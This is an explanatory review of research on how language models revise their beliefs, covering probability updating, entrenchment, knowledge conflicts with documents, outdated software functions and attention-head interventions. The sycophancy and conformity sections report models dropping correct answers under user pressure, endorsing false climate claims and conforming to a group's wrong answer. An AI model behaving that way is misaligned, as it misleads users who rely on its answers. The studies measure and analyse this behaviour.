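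| Model | Next 100 flips: full record | Next 100 flips: summary | Next flip: full record | Next flip: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

All nine models treated a full record as worth between 20 and 53 flips instead of the correct 64, so they always gave new evidence too much weight relative to the old. Edwards found the opposite bias, conservatism, in people. The weight the models gave a summary ranged from far too little to more than twice the correct amount. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

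Even the layout of the text mattered. When the sixteen new flips continued the original line instead of starting a new one, three models barely changed the probability they assigned to heads on the next flip.

Most of these errors disappeared when a model wrote down the counts before answering. In the three open-weight models that the researchers tested this way, 64 flips were then worth between 58 and 67, whether the model saw a summary or a full record. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the miscount. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, although Claude Opus 5.5 has a reasoning step that can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave a full record.

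Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep no running count of the evidence and instead re-estimate from the text each time. To test this, they altered the internal activity of two small models to make them answer as if the record had contained more heads or more tails. Sixteen new coin flips removed most of the change, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. A third model kept the altered answer about as well as a natural one, so the explanation may not fit every model.

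This affects forecasting agents that keep notes instead of the original evidence. Even when a note preserves the agent's probability, it can make that probability easier or harder for later news to change.

Written calculation also worked better in Jhang's experiments on problems with known correct answers. One type of problem gives the base rate of a condition and the accuracy of a test for it. If the base rate is 10%, the detection rate 90% and the false-positive rate 10%, someone who tests positive has a 50% probability of having the condition. When models briefly wrote out the arithmetic, their error was close to the smallest possible. Asking for five candidate probabilities worked less well, and asking the model to weight each candidate raised the average error by another 2.75 percentage points.

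### Revisions without new evidence

A model can also grow surer of its starting view merely by reasoning about it. *Martingale Score* measures this by fitting a line through many revisions:

revision = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief

The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero under the martingale property. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise more, or fall less, than beliefs that start low. The researchers interpret this as entrenchment.

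They had six models reason step by step about forecasting questions, opinions posted for debate on Reddit and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o then rated the belief expressed at each stage of the reasoning from 0 to 1. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. At 0.037, two beliefs that start 50 percentage points apart move another 2 points apart with each step, a small effect that can add up over a long chain of reasoning.

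Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o rates a starting belief too high by chance, the next revision tends to look like a decrease, which lowers the score. However, a positive score doesn't show whether the starting or final belief was wrong. The model being tested may have ended up too confident, or its opening words may have been more cautious than its knowledge justified.

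Accuracy helps to decide between these explanations. On forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, as expected if the reasoning had made models overconfident. The paper did not establish the same link for conference decisions. All three negative scores on that task came from prompts that told the model to stick to its starting view. Those prompts should have produced the most entrenchment, so the measure may not work as intended for that task.

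Telling models to think critically hardly lowered the average score, which was 0.072 with the prompt and 0.075 without it. Debate between two copies of a model looked more promising for forecasts, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. In the other two subjects, most debate scores were still positive.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested models' commitment to a first answer in a way that is impossible with people. Researchers can delete a model's answer from its context, whereas a person would remember it.

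A model first chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from its token probabilities. A second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described a fictional adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. The model then answered again.

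When the adviser disagreed with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, the model never changed it. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new evidence about the city.

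When the researchers showed the model a wrong answer to an easy question about even numbers, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying. It may still copy to some extent on harder questions, where mistakes are harder for it to detect.

Bayes' rule gives the correct response to the adviser. If p is the model's confidence in its first answer and r is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees:

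posterior odds = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − r) ÷ r

The odds fall below 1 only when p is less than r, so the model should switch only if the adviser is more likely than the model to be right. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched more often than not below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
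| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The model usually changed its answer when an adviser disagreed, even if the model had been 75% confident and the adviser's accuracy was only 50%, which is chance on a two-option question. Across all adviser accuracy levels, when the model's first answer was hidden from it, disagreement shifted its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants, compared with 1.10 times for agreement.

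Gemma therefore shows both failures. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how far its final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points:

| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

When the model sees its own answer and then meets disagreement, it makes two errors that partly cancel. Seeing its answer gives it a large, unjustified boost in confidence, and it then overreacts to the disagreement, which leaves its final confidence only 8.6 points too high. A researcher who tested only this condition would conclude that the model updates fairly well.

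GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to an answer more often when it was visible, and GPT-4o overreacted to disagreement. The researchers couldn't measure overreaction in o1-preview because they had no access to its token probabilities. These models are now old, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, points to the same tendency to favor their own answers. It reports that models were up to 26% more confident in an answer of their own than in an identical one from a user.

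### Giving way under disagreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured it in eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. Each model first answered a question on its own. Over the next three turns, the user insisted on a particular wrong answer, or on a particular position if the question had no right answer. Two other models judged each reply. Human annotators checked a sample of 120 replies on which the two judges agreed, and reached the same judgment on 118.

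| Type of question | Model ended up endorsing the user's position |
|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles where one clue rules out the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Puzzles where at least four clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The two kinds of puzzle question came in pairs with identical clues, so the difference between them comes from how hard the user's claim is to check. When 12 or 16 clues were needed, models adopted the wrong answer in 48.0% of conversations.

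Yang and colleagues then used each model's first answers in other conversations to separate the harder puzzle questions it could solve from those it could not. Models gave up the right answer in 3.5% of conversations about questions they could reliably solve, and adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about questions they could rarely or never solve. Most of the failures therefore happened when a model had no dependable answer and followed a confident user.

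Letting Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna reason as long as possible removed the problem on puzzles. Their rates on the harder questions fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero, mostly because the models could now solve those questions. However, Claude's replies to some of the largest puzzles exceeded the length limit. Among conversations observed under both settings, its rate fell by only 7.8 points. Reasoning helped less with personal choices. Claude endorsed the user's choice less often, but GPT-5.6 Luna still did so about 90% of the time.

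The user's arguments made little difference. Repeating the answer alone succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, while adding a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal succeeded in about 13%. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) also found that bare assertion worked best in models that process images as well as text. In single-turn tests, it led to a sycophantic answer 58% of the time, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority and 40% for an appeal to what other people think.

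Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers challenged correct answers about climate science from 15 models. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise and invented evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement. Yang and colleagues found a similar figure, 84%.

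The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. A model that changed its answer on only a few questions would count among the 15 even if it kept most of its answers, and the article doesn't give the share of answers that changed. The climate questions may also have been harder to check than common facts.

### Telling evidence from social pressure

A user's disagreement can be legitimate evidence. If a model can't solve a puzzle and the user seems sure of the answer, the user's answer may be the best guess. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the user was always wrong on questions with a known answer, so every concession there counted as a failure. To show whether models defer too much, a test would need users who are sometimes right.

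Asking "Are you sure?" comes closer to pure pressure, because the question contains no argument or alternative answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question changed 4% to 11% of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15% to 34%. Some of the smaller effect may be random variation. To measure such variation, Kumaran and colleagues included a condition in which the model received no advice and could not see its first answer, and recorded how often its answer changed anyway.

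The method also lets researchers vary the adviser's accuracy while keeping the disagreement the same. If a model reacts only to evidence, an adviser with 50% accuracy should have no effect and one with 90% accuracy should have a large one. Gemma did take accuracy into account, responding more to better advisers, but it also reacted strongly to the 50% adviser, which shows that disagreement alone had an effect.

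Researchers also need to know whether the model had the right answer to begin with. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses "true sycophancy" only for cases in which a model answers correctly without pressure and then abandons the answer. But a single correct answer may be a lucky guess, so it is more reliable to use twelve other conversations per question, as Yang and colleagues do.

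A model may follow a group's wrong answer after giving the correct one itself. Bose adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiment, in which several people secretly working with the experimenter give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When the prompt didn't mention the experiment, the three models tested almost never followed the group. When the prompt said it was replicating Asch's study, gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time on the original task, while the two Llama models hardly changed. In some of its replies, gpt-oss-120B gave the correct length before choosing the group's answer. It may have been producing the result it associated with the experiment, or treating the study's name as an instruction to conform.

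In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play real participants in a study of political beliefs. After seeing other people's views, 11 of the models shifted towards those views more consistently than the participants had. Because the models were role-playing, this is evidence about how they imitate people and may not show how they revise their own answers.

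The final answer alone is just as ambiguous for stale facts. A model that first names Tom Bell as mayor of Harwick and then switches to Ana Ruiz after reading the newspaper report may have weighed the report correctly, or it may switch whenever a user objects. To tell which, researchers could give the model an objection without evidence in one conversation, an unreliable forum post in another and the newspaper report in a third, then repeat each conversation with the model's first answer hidden.

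## What happens when a document contradicts what the model learned?

When a document contradicts what recent language models learned in training, they usually give the document's answer. They do this less often when the fact is famous, when their own earlier answer is visible, or when the user tells them to rely on memory. But many models accept false documents about as often as true ones, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that a model updates well. A model can also accept a new fact and then fail to use it in the next step of its reasoning.

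### How the tests work

In a knowledge conflict test, researchers first ask a model a question without any document. This closed-book answer shows what the model has stored in its weights. They then ask again with a document that gives a different answer, and record whether the model adopts the document's answer, keeps its own or gives a third. If a model first names Tom Bell as mayor of Harwick, for instance, they add the report of Ana Ruiz's swearing-in and see which name it gives.

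A single answer given without the document may be a guess, so careful researchers ask the question several times or in several wordings. Checking that the model drops its old answer isn't enough, because almost any text can have that effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier work in which six models dropped learned answers more than 60% of the time when other text came before the question, even if that text was irrelevant.

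The document can be true or false, and a full test needs both kinds. Much of the early work used only false documents, so its results are hard to apply to stale facts.

### From false documents to real ones

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that supported a model's answer and changed a name so that the passages contradicted it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) quotes an altered passage in which Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, models ignored the altered passages about 47% of the time. The 2021 study became the standard evidence that language models often keep to what they learned in training when a document contradicts it.

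Xie and colleagues argued in 2023 that such passages were incoherent, and had a language model write fluent ones instead. One passage gave the capital of the Kingdom of France as Néma, a town in Mauritania, and mentioned a royal palace there and a government website. When a passage like this was the only source, models adopted its answer about 96% of the time. When the prompt also included a passage supporting the answer they had learned, models often gave that answer instead.

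Both teams had used false documents to overturn correct answers. In practice, people usually supply documents because the model may be wrong, so Kortukov and colleagues reversed the design. They asked several models questions from six existing datasets and kept only the questions that a model got wrong and whose source document contradicted its answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the document it was cholera. They then asked these questions again, this time supplying the real document.

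The models rarely kept their wrong answers. Llama 2 7B kept them in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B in 0.1% to 6.2%. On average, Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer 77% of the time and a new wrong answer 21% of the time. Most of its remaining errors therefore look more like misreadings of the document than repetitions of what it had learned.

When a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the document. Asked who headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, one model said Beyoncé, and it gave the same answer after reading an article that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong answer appeared in the document in 33% to 88% of these failures, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias. To test it, they added the model's wrong answer to the prompt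 after the words "Unrelated text". The share of wrong answers that the models kept rose on every dataset, in one case from 0.4% to 12%. But the main experiment added only the model's own answer, so some of the effect may come from placing any wrong answer next to the question.

These results are more reassuring about ordinary mistakes than about stale facts. A model that gets a fact wrong often had little training data about it and may be guessing. But thousands of documents may have repeated a stale fact while it was still true. The prompt also told the models to take the answer directly from the context, and later work shows how much such an instruction matters.

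### Which source the task calls for

Whether a model should follow a document depends on the task. A summary should report the document's claims, while a fact-check should compare them with what the model knows. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) varied the task while keeping the conflict the same. They used questions with at least two defensible answers and kept only those on which a model gave the same answer to every wording of the question and rejected the alternative.

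Each model then received a passage that agreed with its answer, a real passage that supported the other answer, or a passage that made an absurd claim. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to boulders, the real passage might attribute them to the gravity of Mars and the absurd one to an alien dance party. The model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or report both views. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

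Conflict made little difference to copying. It lowered scores on all the other tasks, including those where the instructions said exactly which source to use. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with it, the largest drop of the six models. When it had to answer from memory alone, the results were:

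| Passage shown to GPT-5.2 | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 89.2% |
| Plausibly contradicts it | 33.7% |
| Absurdly contradicts it | 71.8% |

The same model therefore relied too much on memory in one task and too much on the passage in the other. Testing it on only one of these tasks would have suggested a general bias toward memory or toward the passage, depending on the task.

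The 33.7% may make the model look worse than it is. The plausible passages came from real sources, and their answers were defensible. A person who read one might reasonably have changed their mind, but Sun and colleagues counted only the model's original answer as correct. The model did fail to follow the instruction to use memory alone, but that doesn't necessarily mean its judgment was poor.

Being swayed by repetition is a clearer error, because a second copy of the same passage contains no new evidence. In another task, models saw a passage for each side and had to acknowledge both. When the researchers repeated the contradicting passage several times, the share of errors in which a model gave only that passage's answer rose from 23% to 48%. A search tool that returns five copies of one news agency story could have a similar effect.

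Sun and colleagues also found the conflict in models that grade other models. They asked GPT-4o to judge whether answers matched a reference answer. One question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer being graded repeated a passage's recommendation to use motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful, although its task was only to check for a match. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. Many knowledge conflict tests use a model as the grader, so their results may contain some of the bias they are meant to measure.

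### Trying to reconcile the findings

Jeripity Venkata proposes that the contradictory results come from three situations. When a model sees only a document, the document's quality should matter most. When the model's own answer is also an option, the strength of its knowledge should matter most. Instructions that specify which source to use should override both factors.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, mostly about films and books, and paired each with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In one condition, the sentence preceded the question. In another, the model's closed-book answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. Jeripity Venkata also ran a separate test on 100 of the questions, telling models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.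 The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. Obscure and famous facts are the bottom and top thirds by Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Sentence alone | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, famous facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
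| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When instructed to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer nearly every time. This instruction changed the results far more than anything else in the study. Its effect also shows that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still had the correct answers available when they gave false ones. They seem to have treated the sentence as a premise of the question, which is reasonable when a user supplies a fact and then asks about it.

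The strength of a model's knowledge mattered too, at least once its own answer was visible. Each time a subject's page views rose by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of giving the false answer fell by 31% to 40%, though Gemini's result did not hold up under every method of analysis. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) found a starker contrast in Llama 3 8B. The model accepted false statements about a country's capital 0.5% of the time and false statements about who had won an Olympic event 77% of the time. Wording the false capital as a recent change, as in "has just become the capital", raised acceptance only to 2.4%. This caution is reasonable because capitals rarely change, but it would be a problem for a famous fact that really had changed.

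The effect of showing a model its own answer is harder to interpret. Jeripity Venkata treats it as a contest between the document and the model's training. But Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with hidden answers showed that a model is more likely to keep an answer simply because the answer is visible, which could also explain these results. When the prompt quoted GPT-5.5's answer after the words "You said", the model still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time. When the same answer appeared as an earlier turn of its own, the figure fell to 84.0%, although the model's stored knowledge was the same in both cases.

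The weakest part of Jeripity Venkata's study is its claim that the coherence of the documents explains why Longpre's and Xie's teams disagreed, because the study did not vary coherence. Its false sentences were crude, unsupported assertions, and some were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Four of the five models still accepted nearly all of these sentences. A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that models have changed since 2021, because developers now train them heavily to follow instructions and use the text that users provide.

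Differences in the instructions and questions may also explain why GPT-5.5 resisted false sentences so well when told to use its own knowledge, while GPT-5.2 did so badly in Sun and colleagues' memory task. Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might be wrong and asked about facts with one settled answer. Sun and colleagues used full passages and questions with more than one answer.

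### Facts that change and facts that don't

None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell when a new claim is likely to be true. A report that a baseball player has joined another team deserves more trust than a report that he was born in a different city, because a player's team can change but his birthplace can't. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested whether models take this difference into account.

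They took from Wikidata, a public database, 2,380 facts that had changed during 2025 and a similar number that cannot change. All but one of their models had a knowledge cutoff before 2025. They had a language model write true and false passages of three or four sentences about each fact. A model that updates well should accept a true passage about a player's new team and reject a false one about his birthplace.

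| Model | Gave the false answer about a stable fact | Gave the new answer about a changed fact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 94.0% | 83.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 91.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Phi-4 mini | 76.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 63.7% |

Five of the six models accepted false passages about stable facts more often than true passages about changed ones. The two sets contain different questions, so small differences between the acceptance rates mean little, but an ideal model would accept nearly 0% of the false passages and nearly 100% of the true ones.

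Accepting a false passage can be reasonable, because a model may not know where a particular player was born. But GPT-OSS-120B answered 57% of the stable questions correctly without a document and only 34% with a false passage, so it lost about four in ten of the correct answers it could otherwise give.

These models write out their reasoning, so Wallat and colleagues could look for where it went wrong. They had another model check samples of 1,000 reasoning traces. The table shows the percentage of traces that contained each step.

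| Step in the reasoning | Qwen3 8B, stable fact and false passage | Qwen3 8B, changed fact and true passage | GPT-OSS-120B, stable fact and false passage | GPT-OSS-120B, changed fact and true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the passage conflicts with memory | 16.8 | 10.2 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| Recognises whether the fact can change | 16.9 | 29.4 | 79.0 | 90.9 |
| Uses this to accept or reject the passage | 3.1 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 62.9 |

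Wallat and colleagues conclude that smaller models fail to detect the conflict, while larger ones detect it but don't act on it. Qwen3 8B fits the conclusion about smaller models. It had correctly answered half of the sampled stable questions without a document, yet only 17% of its traces mentioned a conflict.

The second half needs qualifying. GPT-OSS-120B noted a conflict in 42% of traces about stable facts and only 20% of those about changed ones, so detection is far from solved. Its failure to act on what it recognised was mostly limited to stable facts. It recognised that a fact was fixed in 79% of traces but used this to judge the passage in only 3.5%. When facts had changed, it usually used what it had recognised. It did so in far more traces than those that mentioned a conflict, so it could apparently accept that a player had moved without first recalling the old team. Size may not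 be the cause of the difference between models, since there was only one model of each size and they came from different companies.

Prompting helped the models update on changed facts but not reject false passages about stable ones. One prompt gave the models today's date and their knowledge cutoff, and a second also asked them to consider whether the answer might change over time. With the second prompt, GPT-OSS-20B gave the new answer about changed facts 72% of the time, up from 52%, and GPT-OSS-120B improved from 64% to 75%. For stable facts, GPT-OSS-120B still accepted about 57% of false passages, and GPT-OSS-20B accepted slightly more than before. The models wrote much more about change in their reasoning, but this did not help them reject false claims, so the reasoning a model writes may not be what determines its answer.

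GPT-OSS-120B used this kind of reasoning in 28% of traces about changed facts when the prompt gave no date for the passage, but in only 20% when the prompt said the passage came from 2025, after the cutoff. This is odd, because a later date should have made a change seem more likely.

### Carrying a new fact through several steps

A model can read that Ana Ruiz is mayor, repeat her name when asked, and still address the mayor's invitation to Tom Bell, who was mayor in its training data. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a test for this kind of failure. Its 1,500 problems cover programming, mathematics and chains of facts. A typical fact question asks where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. The model must identify the prime minister, then the spouse, then the birthplace, so if it starts with the wrong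 prime minister, the later steps will be wrong too.

For each problem, the researchers listed the individual facts a solver needs, between four and five on average. They asked the model about each fact ten times and counted it as missing if the correct answer was not the model's most common one. The model then tried the whole problem twice, once without help and once with the missing facts in the prompt. In the main score, an attempt succeeds only if the final answer is correct and the reasoning agrees with every required fact. The table shows how adding the missing facts changed this score.

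| Model | Chains of facts | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% → 13.1% | 18.7% → 18.1% | 34.8% → 33.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% → 83.6% | 17.4% → 18.3% | 48.3% → 49.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3% → 77.7% | 27.2% → 27.8% | 68.8% → 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% → 70.8% | 35.9% → 36.8% | 79.3% → 86.4% |

Updated facts led to very large gains on chains of facts for three of the four models. Feng and colleagues emphasise that updated facts can also make performance worse, but the drops in this table are within the margin of error. When the prompt contained only the necessary facts, even a model with 1.7 billion parameters could carry a new fact through several steps, although the much larger Llama 3.2 11B could not.

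The 1.7-billion-parameter model did much worse when the prompt also contained facts for other problems. Its score fell from 83.6% to 59.3% with the missing facts for ten problems in the prompt, and to 22.2% with those for 500. Qwen3 8B fell from 77.7% to 51.5%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. Much of the difficulty for the Qwen models is therefore finding the right fact among many, as it would be with a long page of search results.

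Small error rates also compound. A model that uses each fact correctly 95% of the time will use four in a row correctly only 81% of the time if the errors are independent. Averaged over all the models, 8% to 15% of the facts, depending on the subject, were the first to go wrong in their problem, and another 8% to 32% were lost after that first error.

A correct final answer can hide these errors, so tests that check only the final answer will overstate how well a model has updated. With the updates in its prompt, Llama 3.2 11B answered 34% of the fact chains correctly, but its reasoning agreed with all the facts in only 13%. Feng and colleagues suggest that some correct answers were coincidences, for instance when the old and new presidents' spouses were born in the same place.

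The stricter score has the opposite weakness, because it can penalise a model for solving a problem another way. When Qwen3 1.7B reasoned at length about the mathematics problems, its correct answers rose from 58% to 76%, but its stricter score fell from 49% to 7%, probably because it skipped or replaced some of the steps on the researchers' list. On fact chains, however, long reasoning reduced correct answers from 91% to 51%.

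TRACK also groups outdated facts with unknown ones. It counts a fact as missing whether the model names the previous prime minister or has no information about the current one's spouse. Only the outdated name conflicts with the new fact, so the scores don't show how much harder it is to replace a fact than to learn a new one.

### Software that changed after training

Programming assistants often have this problem because software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, keep changing. A model may have learned to add rows to a table with `df.append`, a function in the Python library pandas, but current versions require `pd.concat`. Its training data may contain many examples of the old function and few or none of the new one. The failure is easy to detect in code because a program that calls a missing function stops with an error.

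Bae and colleagues had three Llama 3 models write solutions to short Python exercises and noted which functions each solution used. They then repeated each exercise with a notice that one of those functions no longer existed, which contradicted what the model had learned. The table gives the percentage of answers that avoided that function.

| Model | Notice removes a function | Notice removes an operator |
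|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 3B | 15.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.4% | 10.6% |

Even the largest model did not follow the notice more than 80% of the time. The two larger models less often followed notices that an operator, such as the plus sign, had been removed, perhaps because operators are so basic that their removal is implausible.

Another version of the notice named an exact replacement. With that version, the 8-billion-parameter model switched completely to the new function in 25.7% of answers and used both the old and new functions in another 13.8%. Bae and colleagues suggest that naming a replacement may hurt, because a smaller share of the switched programs worked. But the share of all answers that switched and worked was 14.1% with or without a named replacement, so naming one did no clear harm.

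De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues, in *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle*, used newer models and supplied full documentation. They set 159 problems for NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical work, and pretended that a new version had renamed every function. They either gave each name a capital letter, so that `np.mean` became `np.Mean`, or added `_v2` to the end. Some documentation explained the rule, and some only listed the new names with their arguments, as ordinary documentation does. Each model had up to ten attempts per problem.

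The researchers ran every program on the altered library. They also stripped out the new names and ran it on the real one, which shows whether a failed program would have worked before the supposed update. For the largest model, Qwen3.5 35B, the results were:

| Documentation | Worked with the new names | Worked only with the old names |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the library | – | 81% |
| Capital letter, rule explained | 68% | 0% |
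| Capital letter, names only listed | 36% | 23% |
| `_v2` ending, rule explained | 73% | 0% |
| `_v2` ending, names only listed | 70% | 0% |

The number of problems the model attempted varied between conditions, so differences of a few points mean little. The large difference is between the two kinds of documentation for the capital letters. When the model had to work out the pattern from a list, it often went back to the names it had learned, and it also wrote more code that worked with neither library. The two columns in that row add up to 59%, compared with 81% without a conflict, so the conflict harmed the model's programming as well as its choice of names.

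The `_v2` ending caused far less trouble. Programmers use such endings for new versions, so the change may have been more plausible. It is also easier to apply, because the model can write the name it learned and add the same characters each time.

Smaller models adapted less well. Qwen3.5 9B solved 74% of the problems without a change, 47% when the capital letters were explained, and 14% when it was given only a list of names. None of the models adapted completely, even though the prompt included a warning that code would fail unless it followed the new documentation.

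Both studies used invented changes, and a model may be right to reject a claim that Python has dropped a basic operator. Real updates are more plausible but usually less regular, since they affect a few functions in different ways. TRACK's programming problems use real library functions, and supplying the missing facts hardly raised any model's score. However, this is weak evidence about conflict, because the problems came from an established benchmark and the models had already learned many of the functions. The models also often wrote faulty programs even when they used every function correctly.

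### Inside the model

Researchers have tried to find the parts of a model that determine whether it follows a document or its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the result. Jeripity Venkata cites 2025 research that traced failures to both parts. Some attention heads lost information they had picked up from the document, and some feed-forward networks overwrote it with parametric knowledge.

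In 2024, Jin and colleagues proposed that some attention heads mainly retrieve memories from training while others mainly bring in information from the context. If so, switching off the memory heads should make a model follow its documents, and switching off the context heads should make it rely on its training. This worked for conflicts made by swapping a name in a sentence.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division doesn't hold across different kinds of document. They gave a small Google Gemma model either one false sentence or a coherent false paragraph, then asked it about the capitals of countries. They then switched off individual heads and measured how the probability of the document's answer changed. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, for the four heads with the largest effect in the single-sentence test.

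| Head switched off | After one false sentence | After a coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

Without the head in layer 9, the model followed the single sentence more and the paragraph less. The head therefore pushed the model towards its memory when the document was a single sentence, and towards the document when it was a paragraph. Li and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that the same head carries both memory and context, and that its effect depends on its input from earlier layers.

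Interventions on several heads are hard to combine because each change alters the input to later layers. A head that helps when researchers change it alone may do harm once they have changed others. With the coherent paragraphs, the model assigned a probability of only 0.03 to the answer it had learned. Changing the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

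Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", to avoid this interference. They first use a few examples, four in the main experiments, to find heads that push the model in the desired direction for every kind of conflict. Some do this when the researchers amplify them and others when they suppress them. The model then processes each prompt twice. The first run is normal, and the method saves the output of the chosen heads. In the second run, it adds a multiple of each saved output to the same head:

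adjusted output = output in the second run + scale × output saved from the first run

The scale is positive for heads to amplify and negative for heads to suppress. The saved outputs come from an unmodified run, so changes to early heads can't distort the adjustments to later ones.

Tests of JuICE covered six models with up to 8 billion parameters and 11 datasets, six of which called for the answer from memory and five for the answer in the context. JuICE outperformed the alternatives in most cases. When the goal was to restore memory, it almost completely reversed the models' tendency to repeat a coherent false paragraph. The models had therefore retained the learned answer even when they almost never gave it.

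Detecting a conflict automatically may be harder than steering the answer. Bae and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise conflicts from a model's internal activity on factual questions, then applied it to programming prompts. In Llama 3 8B it reached 81% accuracy at one of 32 layers, but at most layers it did no better than chance. Models this small don't seem to have one general internal signal for a conflict between a document and what they learned in training.

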